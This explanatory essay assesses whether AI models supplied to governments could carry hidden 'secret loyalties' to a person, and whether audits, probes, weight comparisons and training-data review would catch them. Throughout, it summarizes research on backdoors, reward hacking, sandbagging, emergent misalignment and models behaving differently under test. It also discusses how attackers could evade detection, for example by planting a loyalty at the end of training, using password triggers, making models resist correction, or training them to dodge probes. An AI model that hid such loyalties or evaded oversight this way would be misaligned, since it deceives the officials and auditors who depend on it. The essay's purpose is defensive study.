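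The 250-document result is limited evidence about a government model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. The behaviors they chose, producing gibberish and switching languages, are simple and very far from a considered preference for one official. They don't know whether a more complex behavior would need more examples.

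### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Some methods for removing backdoors, such as the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), assume that the defender already knows the signal that activates the backdoor. These methods are of limited use against a secret loyalty, because a team that knew the signal would already have done most of the work of detecting the loyalty.

Bouger and colleagues looked for a way around this. They worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by its own set of three unusual words. When they trained a model to ignore one set, the other backdoors often stopped working too. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French.

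But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues think removing one backdoor also removes another when both removals require similar changes inside the model. They suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing unknown ones too.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a second, known backdoor would erase a hidden one in Qwen3-8B agents, which are models that act through software tools. The hidden behaviors included deleting files and transferring money, and the signals that set them off included a place name or a language. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56 percent of the time. In the other cases, the original survived at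 least partly, or its signal set off the new behavior instead.

Training away the known backdoor then disabled nearly all the hidden backdoors that had survived the first step. Afterward, the original backdoor worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The first step was less effective against models with several hidden backdoors, erasing only about 36 percent of them. At least one cleaned model still contained traces of the original signal, although its behavior had returned to normal.

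This result is probably the most encouraging one for skeptics, because the defender didn't have to know what the backdoor was. A government team could retrain a model the same way as a routine precaution, without accusing anyone, though it would need permission from the model's controllers. It should also keep a copy of the original weights, because removing a loyalty might destroy the evidence that it existed.

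Nobody knows whether the method would work on a loyalty. If removal carries over only between behaviors that are similar inside the model, practicing on passwords might do little to remove a disposition to favor a person.

### From a password to a person's interests

In the experiments above, the model responds to a signal in a way the researchers chose beforehand. A model with a broad secret loyalty would judge for itself when and how to help its principal, even in situations that nobody described during training. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built is between the two. According to Forethought, whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty is still an open question.

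Kwon, the first author of the position paper on secret loyalties, has argued that a broad loyalty is probably harder to instill than a simple backdoor. He reasoned that a backdoor only has to connect a pattern with an output, while a loyal model must learn who the principal is, what would serve that person's interests and how to apply this in unfamiliar situations. Teaching it all this would probably take more training data, which would give colleagues more to find.

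One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave. A written instruction could therefore get the model to play the part without further training. The commenter added that models are trained on a huge number of examples of people with a concealed bias, such as advertisers and propagandists, so linking that pattern to a signal should take only a little training.

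Kwon accepted that the model wouldn't need to learn these facts, and narrowed his claim. He replied that the hard part is getting the model to pursue someone's interests as a goal, because reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf is quite different from playing a known character when a signal appears. He still thinks instilling such a goal is harder than planting a simple backdoor, but says how much harder is an open question. The commenter also thought the best way to find out would be to do the training.

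The commenter seems right about the model's knowledge, at least when the principal is famous. A model has read a great deal about a head of state, but it may have read almost nothing about an agency's deputy director and would have to guess what he wants. But the example of a written instruction is weak evidence about training, because an instruction works only while it is in the model's context. The example shows that a model can act loyally, not whether a loyalty in the weights would last.

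A loyalty's breadth also affects whether it survives further training. A broad loyalty has more occasions to appear during that training, so trainers have more to correct. It wouldn't have the protection that a password backdoor gets from staying dormant until someone enters the password.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) argues that a broadly loyal model's loyalty would have to be "incorrigible", meaning that the model would resist attempts to modify it, including attempts to change its values. If so, an attacker would have to train the model both to have the loyalty and to preserve it. For example, the model might pretend to have good values whenever it suspected that evaluators were trying to train the loyalty out.

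That is much more than any of the sleeper agents had to do. Their backdoors survived because training didn't reach them, and the models didn't need to understand that someone was trying to change them. An incorrigible model might also resist the principal's own corrections if its loyalty came out slightly wrong or he later wanted something different.

Banerjee wonders whether defenders could use the same idea to train a model to resist having a loyalty inserted, and would like to see more research on it.

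### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training can also teach a model more than the trainer intended, which is called misgeneralization. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on one narrow task, writing insecure code, also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The paper calls this emergent misalignment.

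Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能* (2026), reports that after the fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and on other questions it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The effect also appeared in a coding model from Alibaba. It is unclear how the behavior spreads from one task to another.

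If a secret loyalty spread like this, a model trained to shield one minister might become dishonest about many other subjects. Staff who had never heard of the minister's problems would then have reason to complain about the model.

However, the spread depends on what the training examples imply. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier version of the same research, reports that the broader misalignment disappeared when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another test, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a signal was present. The broader misalignment then also appeared only with the signal, so testing without the signal could miss it.

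Banerjee doubts that misgeneralization will hold attackers back, based on two sets of experiments, one by Lamerton and Roger and the other from a project called Phantom Transfer. The experiments are reasonable evidence about the models involved, but researchers can detect unintended behavior only in the questions they think to test, and thousands of staff using a model for real work will ask much stranger ones.

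Later training could remove this clue. If a loyalty misfires in ordinary conversations, graders will see the misfires and penalize them, but the rarer behavior they never see might remain. Safety training would then leave the model with a loyalty that misfires less often, much as adversarial training made the sleeper agents better at recognizing their signal. No experiment has tested this on a loyalty, but the possibility is a reason not to treat good behavior after safety training as proof that the training worked.

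### The last change and the next update

All of this matters less if little training follows the tampering. Banerjee imagines a training run that lasts a year. A loyalty inserted in the ninth month has to survive three more months of legitimate training, but one inserted at the very end faces no further training, so the attacker doesn't need to make the model incorrigible.

Controllers are unusually well placed to make the last change to a model, because they can influence when training ends and order one more adjustment after the safety team has finished. In a program like the US military's, where teams mostly build on finished models by giving them documents and instructions, the weights might then stay the same for months.

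But Banerjee points out that frontier models are "never really done training", so an attacker can't count on any particular version being the last.

If engineers continue training from the altered weights, the loyalty has to survive that training, and the sleeper agent experiments leave it uncertain whether it would. If the supplier instead sends a new model trained from its own clean copy, the loyalty is gone, however durable it was. The controllers would have to install it again, which means getting the same access, leaving another entry in the logs and perhaps talking again to an engineer who may have reconsidered. They could avoid some of this if the loyalty came from training data that the team reuses for every version, but that data would stay in the archive, where an auditor could find it.

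How long a loyalty must last depends on what the principal wants from it. A principal who wants to tilt a single procurement decision may need it for only a few weeks, but one who hopes to influence a ministry for ten years needs it to outlast many versions of the model. That principal also needs a way to check after each update whether the loyalty is still there. Banerjee sees this as an opportunity for defenders, because any test that reveals the loyalty to an attacker is one they might find too.

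## What behavioral tests can find

Somebody will probably test a model before a government gives it to its staff. The simplest test is a black-box audit, which doesn't require the model's weights and so can be done even if the supplier won't share them with the government.

Skeptics expect behavioral tests to expose a secret loyalty before any staff use the model. Lamerton and Roger provide the most direct evidence, because they built models with a secret loyalty and varied how much the auditors knew about it.

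### How the hidden loyalty behaved

All three Qwen models were loyal to the same politician, whom the paper doesn't name. The loyalty was meant to activate when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, even if it involved violence or sabotage. Users who only wanted to support him were meant to get ordinary suggestions, such as joining an advocacy group.

The researchers checked this on new conversations, using another AI model as the judge. Among 200 conversations that met the activation condition, the loyalty appeared in 70.0 percent for the smallest and largest models and 69.5 percent for the middle one. The models behaved normally in 97.5 to 98.5 percent of conversations that were about the politician they were loyal to but did not meet the activation condition, and in at least 99 percent of those where the user was extreme but supported somebody else. In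 everyday chats, their word choice was statistically almost the same as that of the original Qwen models.

The judge's labels matched a human reader's on 45 of 50 conversations. The other five were false positives, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower than measured.

The loyalty was also much harder to instill than a password backdoor. A backdoor that the researchers trained for comparison worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to work 70 percent of the time. This supports Kwon's view that loyalties and password backdoors are different problems.

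A less carefully trained version of the middle model misgeneralized much more often. It showed the behavior in 39 percent of conversations with extreme users who opposed the politician, and in 19 percent of those about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled him. After allowing for the judge's errors, the researchers think the second figure is closer to 13 percent.

### What the auditors found

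Lamerton and Roger audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer and letting it continue, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times, giving 150 answers per model at each level. The table shows the share of those answers that revealed the loyalty.

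| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

An auditor who didn't know the principal found no sign of the loyalty, even in the careless version. Knowing the principal helped a little. Direct questions worked best on the middle model, where 5 of 30 answers revealed the loyalty.

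Part of the explanation may be that these techniques mostly involve asking a model about its loyalty, not putting it in a situation where it would act on it. So the researchers also used Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool in which an automated agent holds long conversations with a model, simulating the users and software tools, then scores the model's behavior. They ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level. Unless the auditor knew who the principal was, the loyal behavior never appeared, and the trained models' scores were close to those of untouched ones.

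When Petri's agent had full information, the behavior appeared in 40 percent of the audits of the smallest model, 50 percent for the middle one and 40 percent for the largest. But the original version of the smallest model, which had no secret loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits because it was a weak model that went along with extreme requests. An auditor who hadn't tested that version would have taken the trained model's 8 suspicious audits out of 20 as strong evidence that it was secretly loyal.

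Comparing the real principal with other politicians worked better. Lamerton and Roger repeated the best-informed audit of the middle model with four other politicians in his place, and he stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In a similar check with the simpler techniques, 18 percent of answers revealed a loyalty to him, against 4 to 8 percent for the others. When Petri was given only the politician's name, it found no meaningful difference. So a tester who already suspects both the right person and the right situation has a decent chance of confirming the suspicion.

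### Reading the percentages

These low percentages are easy to misread because most are rates per answer, while a government would want to know the chance that a whole audit finds something.

Suppose each answer had a 10 percent chance of revealing the loyalty, independently of the others. The chance that 30 answers would all reveal nothing is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, so the auditor would have about a 96 percent chance of getting at least one answer that reveals it.

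The answers weren't independent, though, because they came from one model and only ten prompts, and a prompt that fails once will probably fail again. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, the auditor would have only ten tries, and the chance of a hit would drop to 65 percent. It would be even lower if the ten prompts resembled each other, as prompts written by one team tend to.

The zero results also need careful interpretation, because no hits in 150 answers is compatible with a true rate of around 2 percent. At that rate, a thousand varied prompts would produce about 20 revealing answers, and a government has the resources to run that many.

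But somebody would have to recognize those 20 answers. To count as a detection in the experiment, an answer had to name the politician, the activation condition and the behavior. The AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, and the researchers confirmed only 71 after reading them. They could check the answers because they had installed the loyalty themselves. A government tester would have nothing to check a confession against, and models under pressure often invent hidden objectives.

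The best substitute is to give the same prompts to an untouched model. If the program buys its models, this could be the supplier's original copy, before any government changes. If both models produce confessions equally often, the confessions are probably made up. This comparison fails if the supplier's copy already had the loyalty. Another company's model would then be a better control, though a less exact one.

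### A loyalty that barely worked

Lamerton and Roger studied three fairly small models and one kind of loyalty, and they say their audits were also small. The most important limitation here is that the loyalty was unreliable outside conversations like those in the training data. It appeared about 70 percent of the time in the researchers' own test conversations but only 40 to 50 percent of the time in Petri's best-informed audits.

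They also trained three versions of the middle model with a much smaller share of the training data teaching the loyalty. These versions still activated 55.5 to 64.5 percent of the time in the test conversations. In the Petri audits, one version activated in 3 of the 20 audits where the auditor had the most information, and the other two never activated at any level of information.

Skeptics can fairly object that these models passed partly because their loyalty almost never appeared in natural conversations, which would also make it of little use to a principal. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could fix this with better data. That seems plausible, but a loyalty that activates more readily in realistic conversations would also activate more readily in realistic tests, and their experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

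The researchers had more success examining the training data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5 percent of the data had been tampered with, 5 of the 7 conversations given the worst rating were tampered ones. This fell to 3 of 5 at 6.25 percent and 1 of 3 at 3.125 percent.

Lamerton and Roger call this a primary line of defense, but the samples are tiny and show only how often an alarm was correct. In the first set, we would expect about 12 of the 100 conversations to have been tampered with, so the monitor probably gave more than half of those a milder rating. That may not matter much, since one alarming conversation is enough to start an investigation and a monitor can read far more than 100. A bigger concern is that these conversations encouraged political violence, which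 is easy to spot. Examples that teach a model to be slightly kind to one official would look much more ordinary, and an attacker can hide a trait in data that looks innocent. The testers also need the data, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

### Listing the suspects

Banerjee makes the skeptics' best argument about testing, which is that auditors can work through a list of plausible principals. He counts roughly 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials of adversary states, the home country and its allies, and the leaders of AI companies. If he includes every technical insider at those companies, he gets 500 to 2,000.

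In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon agrees that the list is finite but points out that each check takes a lot of work. Testing a suspected password takes one input, while testing for loyalty to a person takes many different situations and a way to tell systematic favoritism from noise. He still sees an advantage for defenders, because they can start investigating whether a model is loyal to its developer, whereas asking whether it has any backdoor gives them no starting point.

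Suppose testers try each principal in 200 situations and run each combination 20 times, the number Lamerton and Roger suggest. Testing 25 principals would then take 100,000 runs (25 × 200 × 20), and testing 2,000 would take 8 million. Testing an untouched model as well would double both figures.

Lamerton and Roger call this kind of exhaustive search computationally prohibitive. That is true for a small research group, but a defense ministry has more money. If each run cost one dollar, an assumed but not unreasonable price, the short list would cost $100,000 and the long one $8 million. According to *AI Integrity*, the value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts had reached $4.3 billion by August 2023.

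False alarms are harder to deal with. The short list has 5,000 combinations of a principal and a situation. If chance alone made 1 percent of combinations look suspicious, testers would have 50 false leads from the short list and 4,000 from the long one. Rerunning the suspicious cases would clear most of these, but it wouldn't clear cases where the model really favors one official over another because of its pre-training data, which is a bias but not a secret loyalty.

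The figure of 200 situations is an assumption, and it is the weakest number in the estimate. A loyalty might activate only when someone drafts a reply to an auditor about one particular contract. If nobody thinks to test that situation, running each of the others 20 times won't reveal the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most threatening candidates and dropping situations that closely resemble ones already covered.

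The list could also be wrong. It might include the defense minister by name when the model is loyal to whoever holds the office. A realistic list for a government program has to include the people who run it, and a junior tester may be reluctant to write down the name of the director who will read the report.

### Swapping the names

The most practical version of this test gives a model the same task twice and changes only who benefits. Kwon and colleagues write in their research agenda that a thorough test would need a prioritized set of principals, scenarios in which those principals' interests are at stake, and matched controls.

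*a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai* gives a small example from the event that Apart Research and Formation Research ran in July 2026. A participant audited a ready-made 7-billion-parameter model, which denied having any hidden loyalty whenever he asked directly. When he gave it identical business and legal scenarios about two entities, it recommended strict scrutiny for one but made excuses for the other's market power and suggested ways to improve its public relations.

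This is weak evidence because it concerns one small model, and the account reports no counts and no comparison with an untouched model, which might also have had a favorite. But it fits Lamerton and Roger's finding that comparing politicians revealed more than asking questions did.

Name-swapping would suit governments well because they have so much real material to test with. Testers could take last year's contract evaluations, swap the bidders' names and see whether the model's recommendation changes. This test should work best on a broad loyalty, because a narrow one could go undetected if none of those files met its activation condition.

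### Pretending to be the principal

Testers can also impersonate the model's principal, the person it is secretly loyal to. The model needs some way to recognize that person, which might be a stated name, facts only the principal would know, or a writing style. Testers can imitate some of these. For example, they could send the same improper request in the names of 25 different officials and check whether the model complies for only one of them.

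A test in which someone just types "I am the minister" may not work, because whoever trained the model may have prepared for such an obvious trick. A convincing imitation would need the minister's real account, his usual phrasing and a believable reason for the request. Officials inside the program could arrange this more easily than outside auditors, though they would need permission to pose as a minister.

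Impersonating the principal also fails if the loyalty doesn't depend on contact with the principal. Lamerton and Roger's models responded to what the user wanted to do, regardless of who the user was, so a tester posing as the politician might never have triggered the loyalty.

If a model acts on its secret loyalty only when given a password, a tester who guesses the right principal and the right situation but lacks the password will see normal behavior. There are about 4.7 billion billion possible passwords of 12 lowercase letters and digits. Trying them all would take about 150 years at a billion guesses a second, which is far faster than any language model can answer. Kwon accepts that an unknown password could block detection in this way.

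He adds that audits during deployment help because the principal's side eventually has to use the password, which may then appear in the logs. A password therefore hides the loyalty much better before deployment than after.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

All these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often tell a test from real work, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The benchmark measures how reliably a model recognizes tests and how easy each test is to recognize.

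Models' awareness of being tested has already affected at least one real audit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews several studies that make this distinction. In one, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether models comply with requests more or less readily when they appear to be under observation, and found a gap of more than 1 percent in only 5 of 25 models. In another, Knecht and colleagues found that models which said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

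Skeptics can take some comfort from this, but these were ordinary models with no deliberately hidden loyalty. Someone who installs a hidden loyalty has a reason to make the model avoid acting on it during tests. Lamerton and Roger's activation condition included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test, which might be one reason their models so rarely activated under Petri.

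Testers can try to keep a model from recognizing a test by making it look more like real work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures against evaluation awareness. Anthropic explains that a later add-on called Dish runs the audit with the standing instructions and software that the model has in real use. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Dish came with Petri 3.0 in May, when Anthropic handed Petri to an independent nonprofit. Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

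More realistic audits don't necessarily expose more bad behavior. In research from Anthropic's fellowship program, giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the audits' average "realism win rate" from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent. The audits tested for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success, and the rate of hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps the models had not been suppressing this behavior in the less realistic audits, or perhaps the more realistic audits still weren't realistic enough.

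*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites a finding that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability. A model may therefore be less likely to notice a loyalty test that looks like a routine comparison of two bids than one about coups and sabotage.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers can look there for signs of a secret loyalty. Kwon points out that a broadly loyal model has to keep considering whether a situation offers a chance to help its principal, even when it decides against acting. A tester might therefore find a line such as "this would help the minister, but it is too risky" above an innocent answer. If the loyalty needs a password, however, such reasoning may appear only after somebody has entered it.

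How useful it is to read a model's written reasoning depends on whether that reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates two properties, faithfulness and monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the model's internal computation. Nobody can observe that directly, so the researchers test whether reading the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. Reasoning is monitorable if someone who reads only the reasoning can detect that something influenced the answer. The researchers measure this by introducing an influence that changes the answer and checking whether the reader notices it.

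Monitorability is closer to what a government tester needs, because the tester only has to know whether the minister's interests affected the model's advice, not everything that happened inside the model.

Written reasoning can be misleading. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that a model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. The text may also help the model work without showing what it is computing, or carry information in a hidden code. As of November 2026, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects what the model computes. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include any such results in its safety framework reports. A government that buys models from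 all three therefore has no common figure from the developers to compare, although outside researchers have tested 18 frontier models with one method.

Comparing the faithfulness of a model's reasoning before and after post-training can show whether that stage made the reasoning less trustworthy. A sudden drop after the government's own changes to a model would be a good reason to look more closely at those changes, although it wouldn't show whether the model was secretly loyal to anyone, or to whom.

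Lamerton and Roger's experiment provides little evidence on any of this, because their Qwen models normally answer without writing out long reasoning first. They did try starting a "hidden scratchpad" for the model to continue, but this revealed nothing from the three main models unless the auditor already knew both the principal and the activation condition.

### Tests the controllers have seen

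The auditors in these experiments examined a finished model that nobody had adjusted to pass their tests. The controllers of a government program might have the tests beforehand and could keep changing the model until it passed.

A pass is much less informative if the controller can test models privately first. Suppose a test catches a secretly loyal model 90 percent of the time, so a controller with one attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. If he can privately test 20 different versions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 88 percent. The official report would then show a single clean result and omit the 19 other versions.

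A new test can fix much of this problem. A version that passed by luck would still have a 90 percent chance of failing the next test, and one that passed because it had learned to recognize the test would reliably pass only similar tests. Testers should therefore keep some scenarios secret from everyone who can change the model, and write new ones for each audit.

Automated tools make new scenarios easy to produce. Petri's agent generates its conversations as it goes, so even someone with the code can't predict exactly what a model will face. But Petri is free to download, and a controller could run it thousands of times to learn what the agent usually does. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate, which would also make it harder for one group to compromise both.

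This private testing takes computing time and produces records. It may also make the loyalty less useful, because a model that stays neutral in every bid comparison, imitation of the minister and replay of last year's files has fewer situations left in which to help its principal. The remaining ones might still be enough for a principal who cares about a single contract, as long as the testers don't replay that contract's file.

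## What inspectors can find in the weights and training data

Behavioral tests miss a loyalty when nobody tries the situation that activates it. A white-box audit could in principle still find it, because the loyalty must be in the weights even while dormant. Inspectors who have the weights can study the model's internal activity or compare the weights with those of an earlier version. If they also have the training data, they can look for the examples that instilled the loyalty.

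Inspectors' access to the weights and training data depends on official procedure. Even if they get everything they ask for, they still have to find a preference for one person among billions of unlabeled numbers.

### Finding a planted objective

Some of the evidence that people can find a model's hidden objective comes from a game Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to have reward hacking as an objective and to conceal it. Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

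Skeptics can reasonably cite this result, but it comes from only four teams, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Players in an auditing game also know that somebody has planted something in the model. Government inspectors wouldn't know that, and they would have to decide when to stop looking.

In another game, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models and found that access to the weights often didn't help, although the earlier game suggests it should.

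### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and varied the training method. They also trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stricter method. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally, which is close to favoring a principal.

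The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and, in most runs, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. The table shows its success rate with some of the tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
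| A way to steer the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper that wrote the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that had the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't require access to the weights. In each, a second AI model writes many varied prompts and passes the answers to the agent.

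The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often name, and activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activity in words. On the easiest models to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stricter training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

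Often a tool produced good evidence and the agent didn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder pointed to features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering toward honesty hurt the investigations, because the models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

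The agent rarely discovered the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers by chatting with the model, and no white-box tool helped. But when the helper had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique on their loyal models, and it revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew the principal.

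Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a program's director could easily dismiss a report that lists ten possible loyalties, at least nine of them wrong. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the choice of tools may matter less as agents become more capable. They also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model.

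### Reading internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns a layer's activations, *h*, into a single score using a list of the same length, *u*, that the inspector has worked out beforehand. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *u* and adds the results to get the score, ⟨*h*, *u*⟩. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the input for a person to review.

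In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had built. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the probes could distinguish inputs that would activate the backdoor from inputs that wouldn't. The researchers had set up the probes using examples that contained neither the signal nor the harmful behavior. They thought this worked because the sleeper agents' activations with and without the signal were so far apart that many different probes would separate them.

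An inspector may not need to know the signal that activates a hidden loyalty to build a useful probe. But a probe scores one input at a time, and it can flag a dormant loyalty only if somebody gives the model an input that activates it. Before deployment, inspectors have to find such an input themselves, which is much the same problem black-box auditors have. A probe should be more useful running alongside the model every day, when thousands of staff supply the inputs and one of them may eventually ask about a contract that activates the loyalty.

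A broad loyalty would probably be harder for a probe to detect than a password backdoor. A model with a password backdoor has an ordinary state and a clearly different disloyal state that the probe can contrast, but a model that always considers the minister's interests may have no ordinary state.

More recent probes are designed to detect deception in general. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on a wide variety of falsehoods and then tested on harder cases, including models that lied about a hidden goal. They were highly effective in at least one of these settings. But comparisons between probes and monitors that read only a model's text have had mixed results. A loyal model also might not need to lie. It could recommend the minister's preferred bidder using only true statements and leaving out unfavorable facts.

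The sleeper agents' designers had not tried to hide anything from probes either. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that researchers can train models to evade probes those models have never encountered. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence about backdoors whose makers didn't expect probing, but the controllers of a government program would expect it.

### Comparing weights with an earlier version

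Inspectors who have an older copy of a model can subtract its weights from the current ones and study the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method called Watch the Weights, which finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most and monitors the model's activity along them. On published collections of backdoored models, it stopped up to 100 percent of requests containing the signal that activates the backdoor, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary requests.

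That best case again depends on an input that contains the signal. Other methods compare the two versions' activations instead of their weights. Researchers have tested one of these on planted false beliefs and similar narrow changes, but not on backdoors that wait for a signal, so nobody can yet say which approach is better.

Comparing versions of a model can't show an inspector why something changed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found signs of censorship on topics sensitive to China. The method could show that the censorship came from post-training, but not that anyone had intended it. It also requires the inspector to train a new reference model for every audit, and it covers only behavior with a narrow activation condition, which excludes the broadest loyalties.

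Comparing two versions of a model should work best when little else changed between them. If an inspector compares the deployed model with the raw pre-trained model, a loyalty is mixed in with all the changes that made the model a usable assistant. But the deployed model should be identical to the version the safety team last approved. A controller who installs a loyalty at the very end avoids exposing it to further training, but makes the change much easier to isolate.

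Comparing a model with an older copy works only if the older copy is authentic and free of the loyalty. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organizations to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They recommend cryptographic signing, which lets a recipient confirm that a file is the one its developer published. But if that file already had the loyalty, subtracting one version from the other would remove the evidence, because both versions contain it.

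### A few edited neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published Lazarus, a method of tampering with a model that involves almost no training (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, *Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). They edited fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers, choosing ones that contribute very little to its normal work. The edited model behaved normally until a certain piece of text appeared, then issued a command the attacker had chosen.

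In one 8-billion-parameter model, seven edited neurons produced the command in at least 98.8 percent of test cases that contained the signal and in none that didn't. Another edited model performed much like the original on standard benchmarks. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the central idea while working on its own in February 2026. This fits Banerjee's expectation that attackers will get much of their help from AI.

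Lazarus is far simpler than a secret loyalty. The number of edited neurons limits how much the model can be made to write, and writing a short fixed command is very different from judging what would help a minister. Lazarus is still relevant because it shows how little of a model someone needs to alter, and because Zeng and colleagues measured how well AI systems can detect the alteration.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited a mixture of 114 edited models and 103 untouched ones. They examined one model at a time for up to two hours, without a clean copy for comparison or any hint about where to look. Astra identified 72.8 percent of the edited models and wrongly flagged only one untouched model. It gave no verdict on the other 102 untouched models and never declared any model clean. Opus 5.5 identified 56.1 percent of the edited models and wrongly declared 47 other edited models clean.

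The researchers also built a statistical detector from features of the edited weights. On models not used to build it, the detector correctly flagged 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent).

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's article about Lazarus gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The paper does give detection and false-alarm rates. But Kirkwood also said that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The paper doesn't resolve this, since every edited model in the test came from the same method, applied to just three original models.

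The false-alarm rates matter a lot when tampering is rare. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1 percent chance that somebody has edited her program's model. If the statistical detector flags the model, the chance rises to only about 9 percent. If Astra flags it, the chance rises to about 43 percent, because Astra so rarely flagged a clean model. But the 43 percent estimate depends on a single false alarm in 103 models.

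Another scanner had a worse version of the same problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested it on 22 models. The scanner correctly identified four of the five models with backdoors, but it labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A government could use such a scanner to decide which models to inspect first, but not to approve a model.

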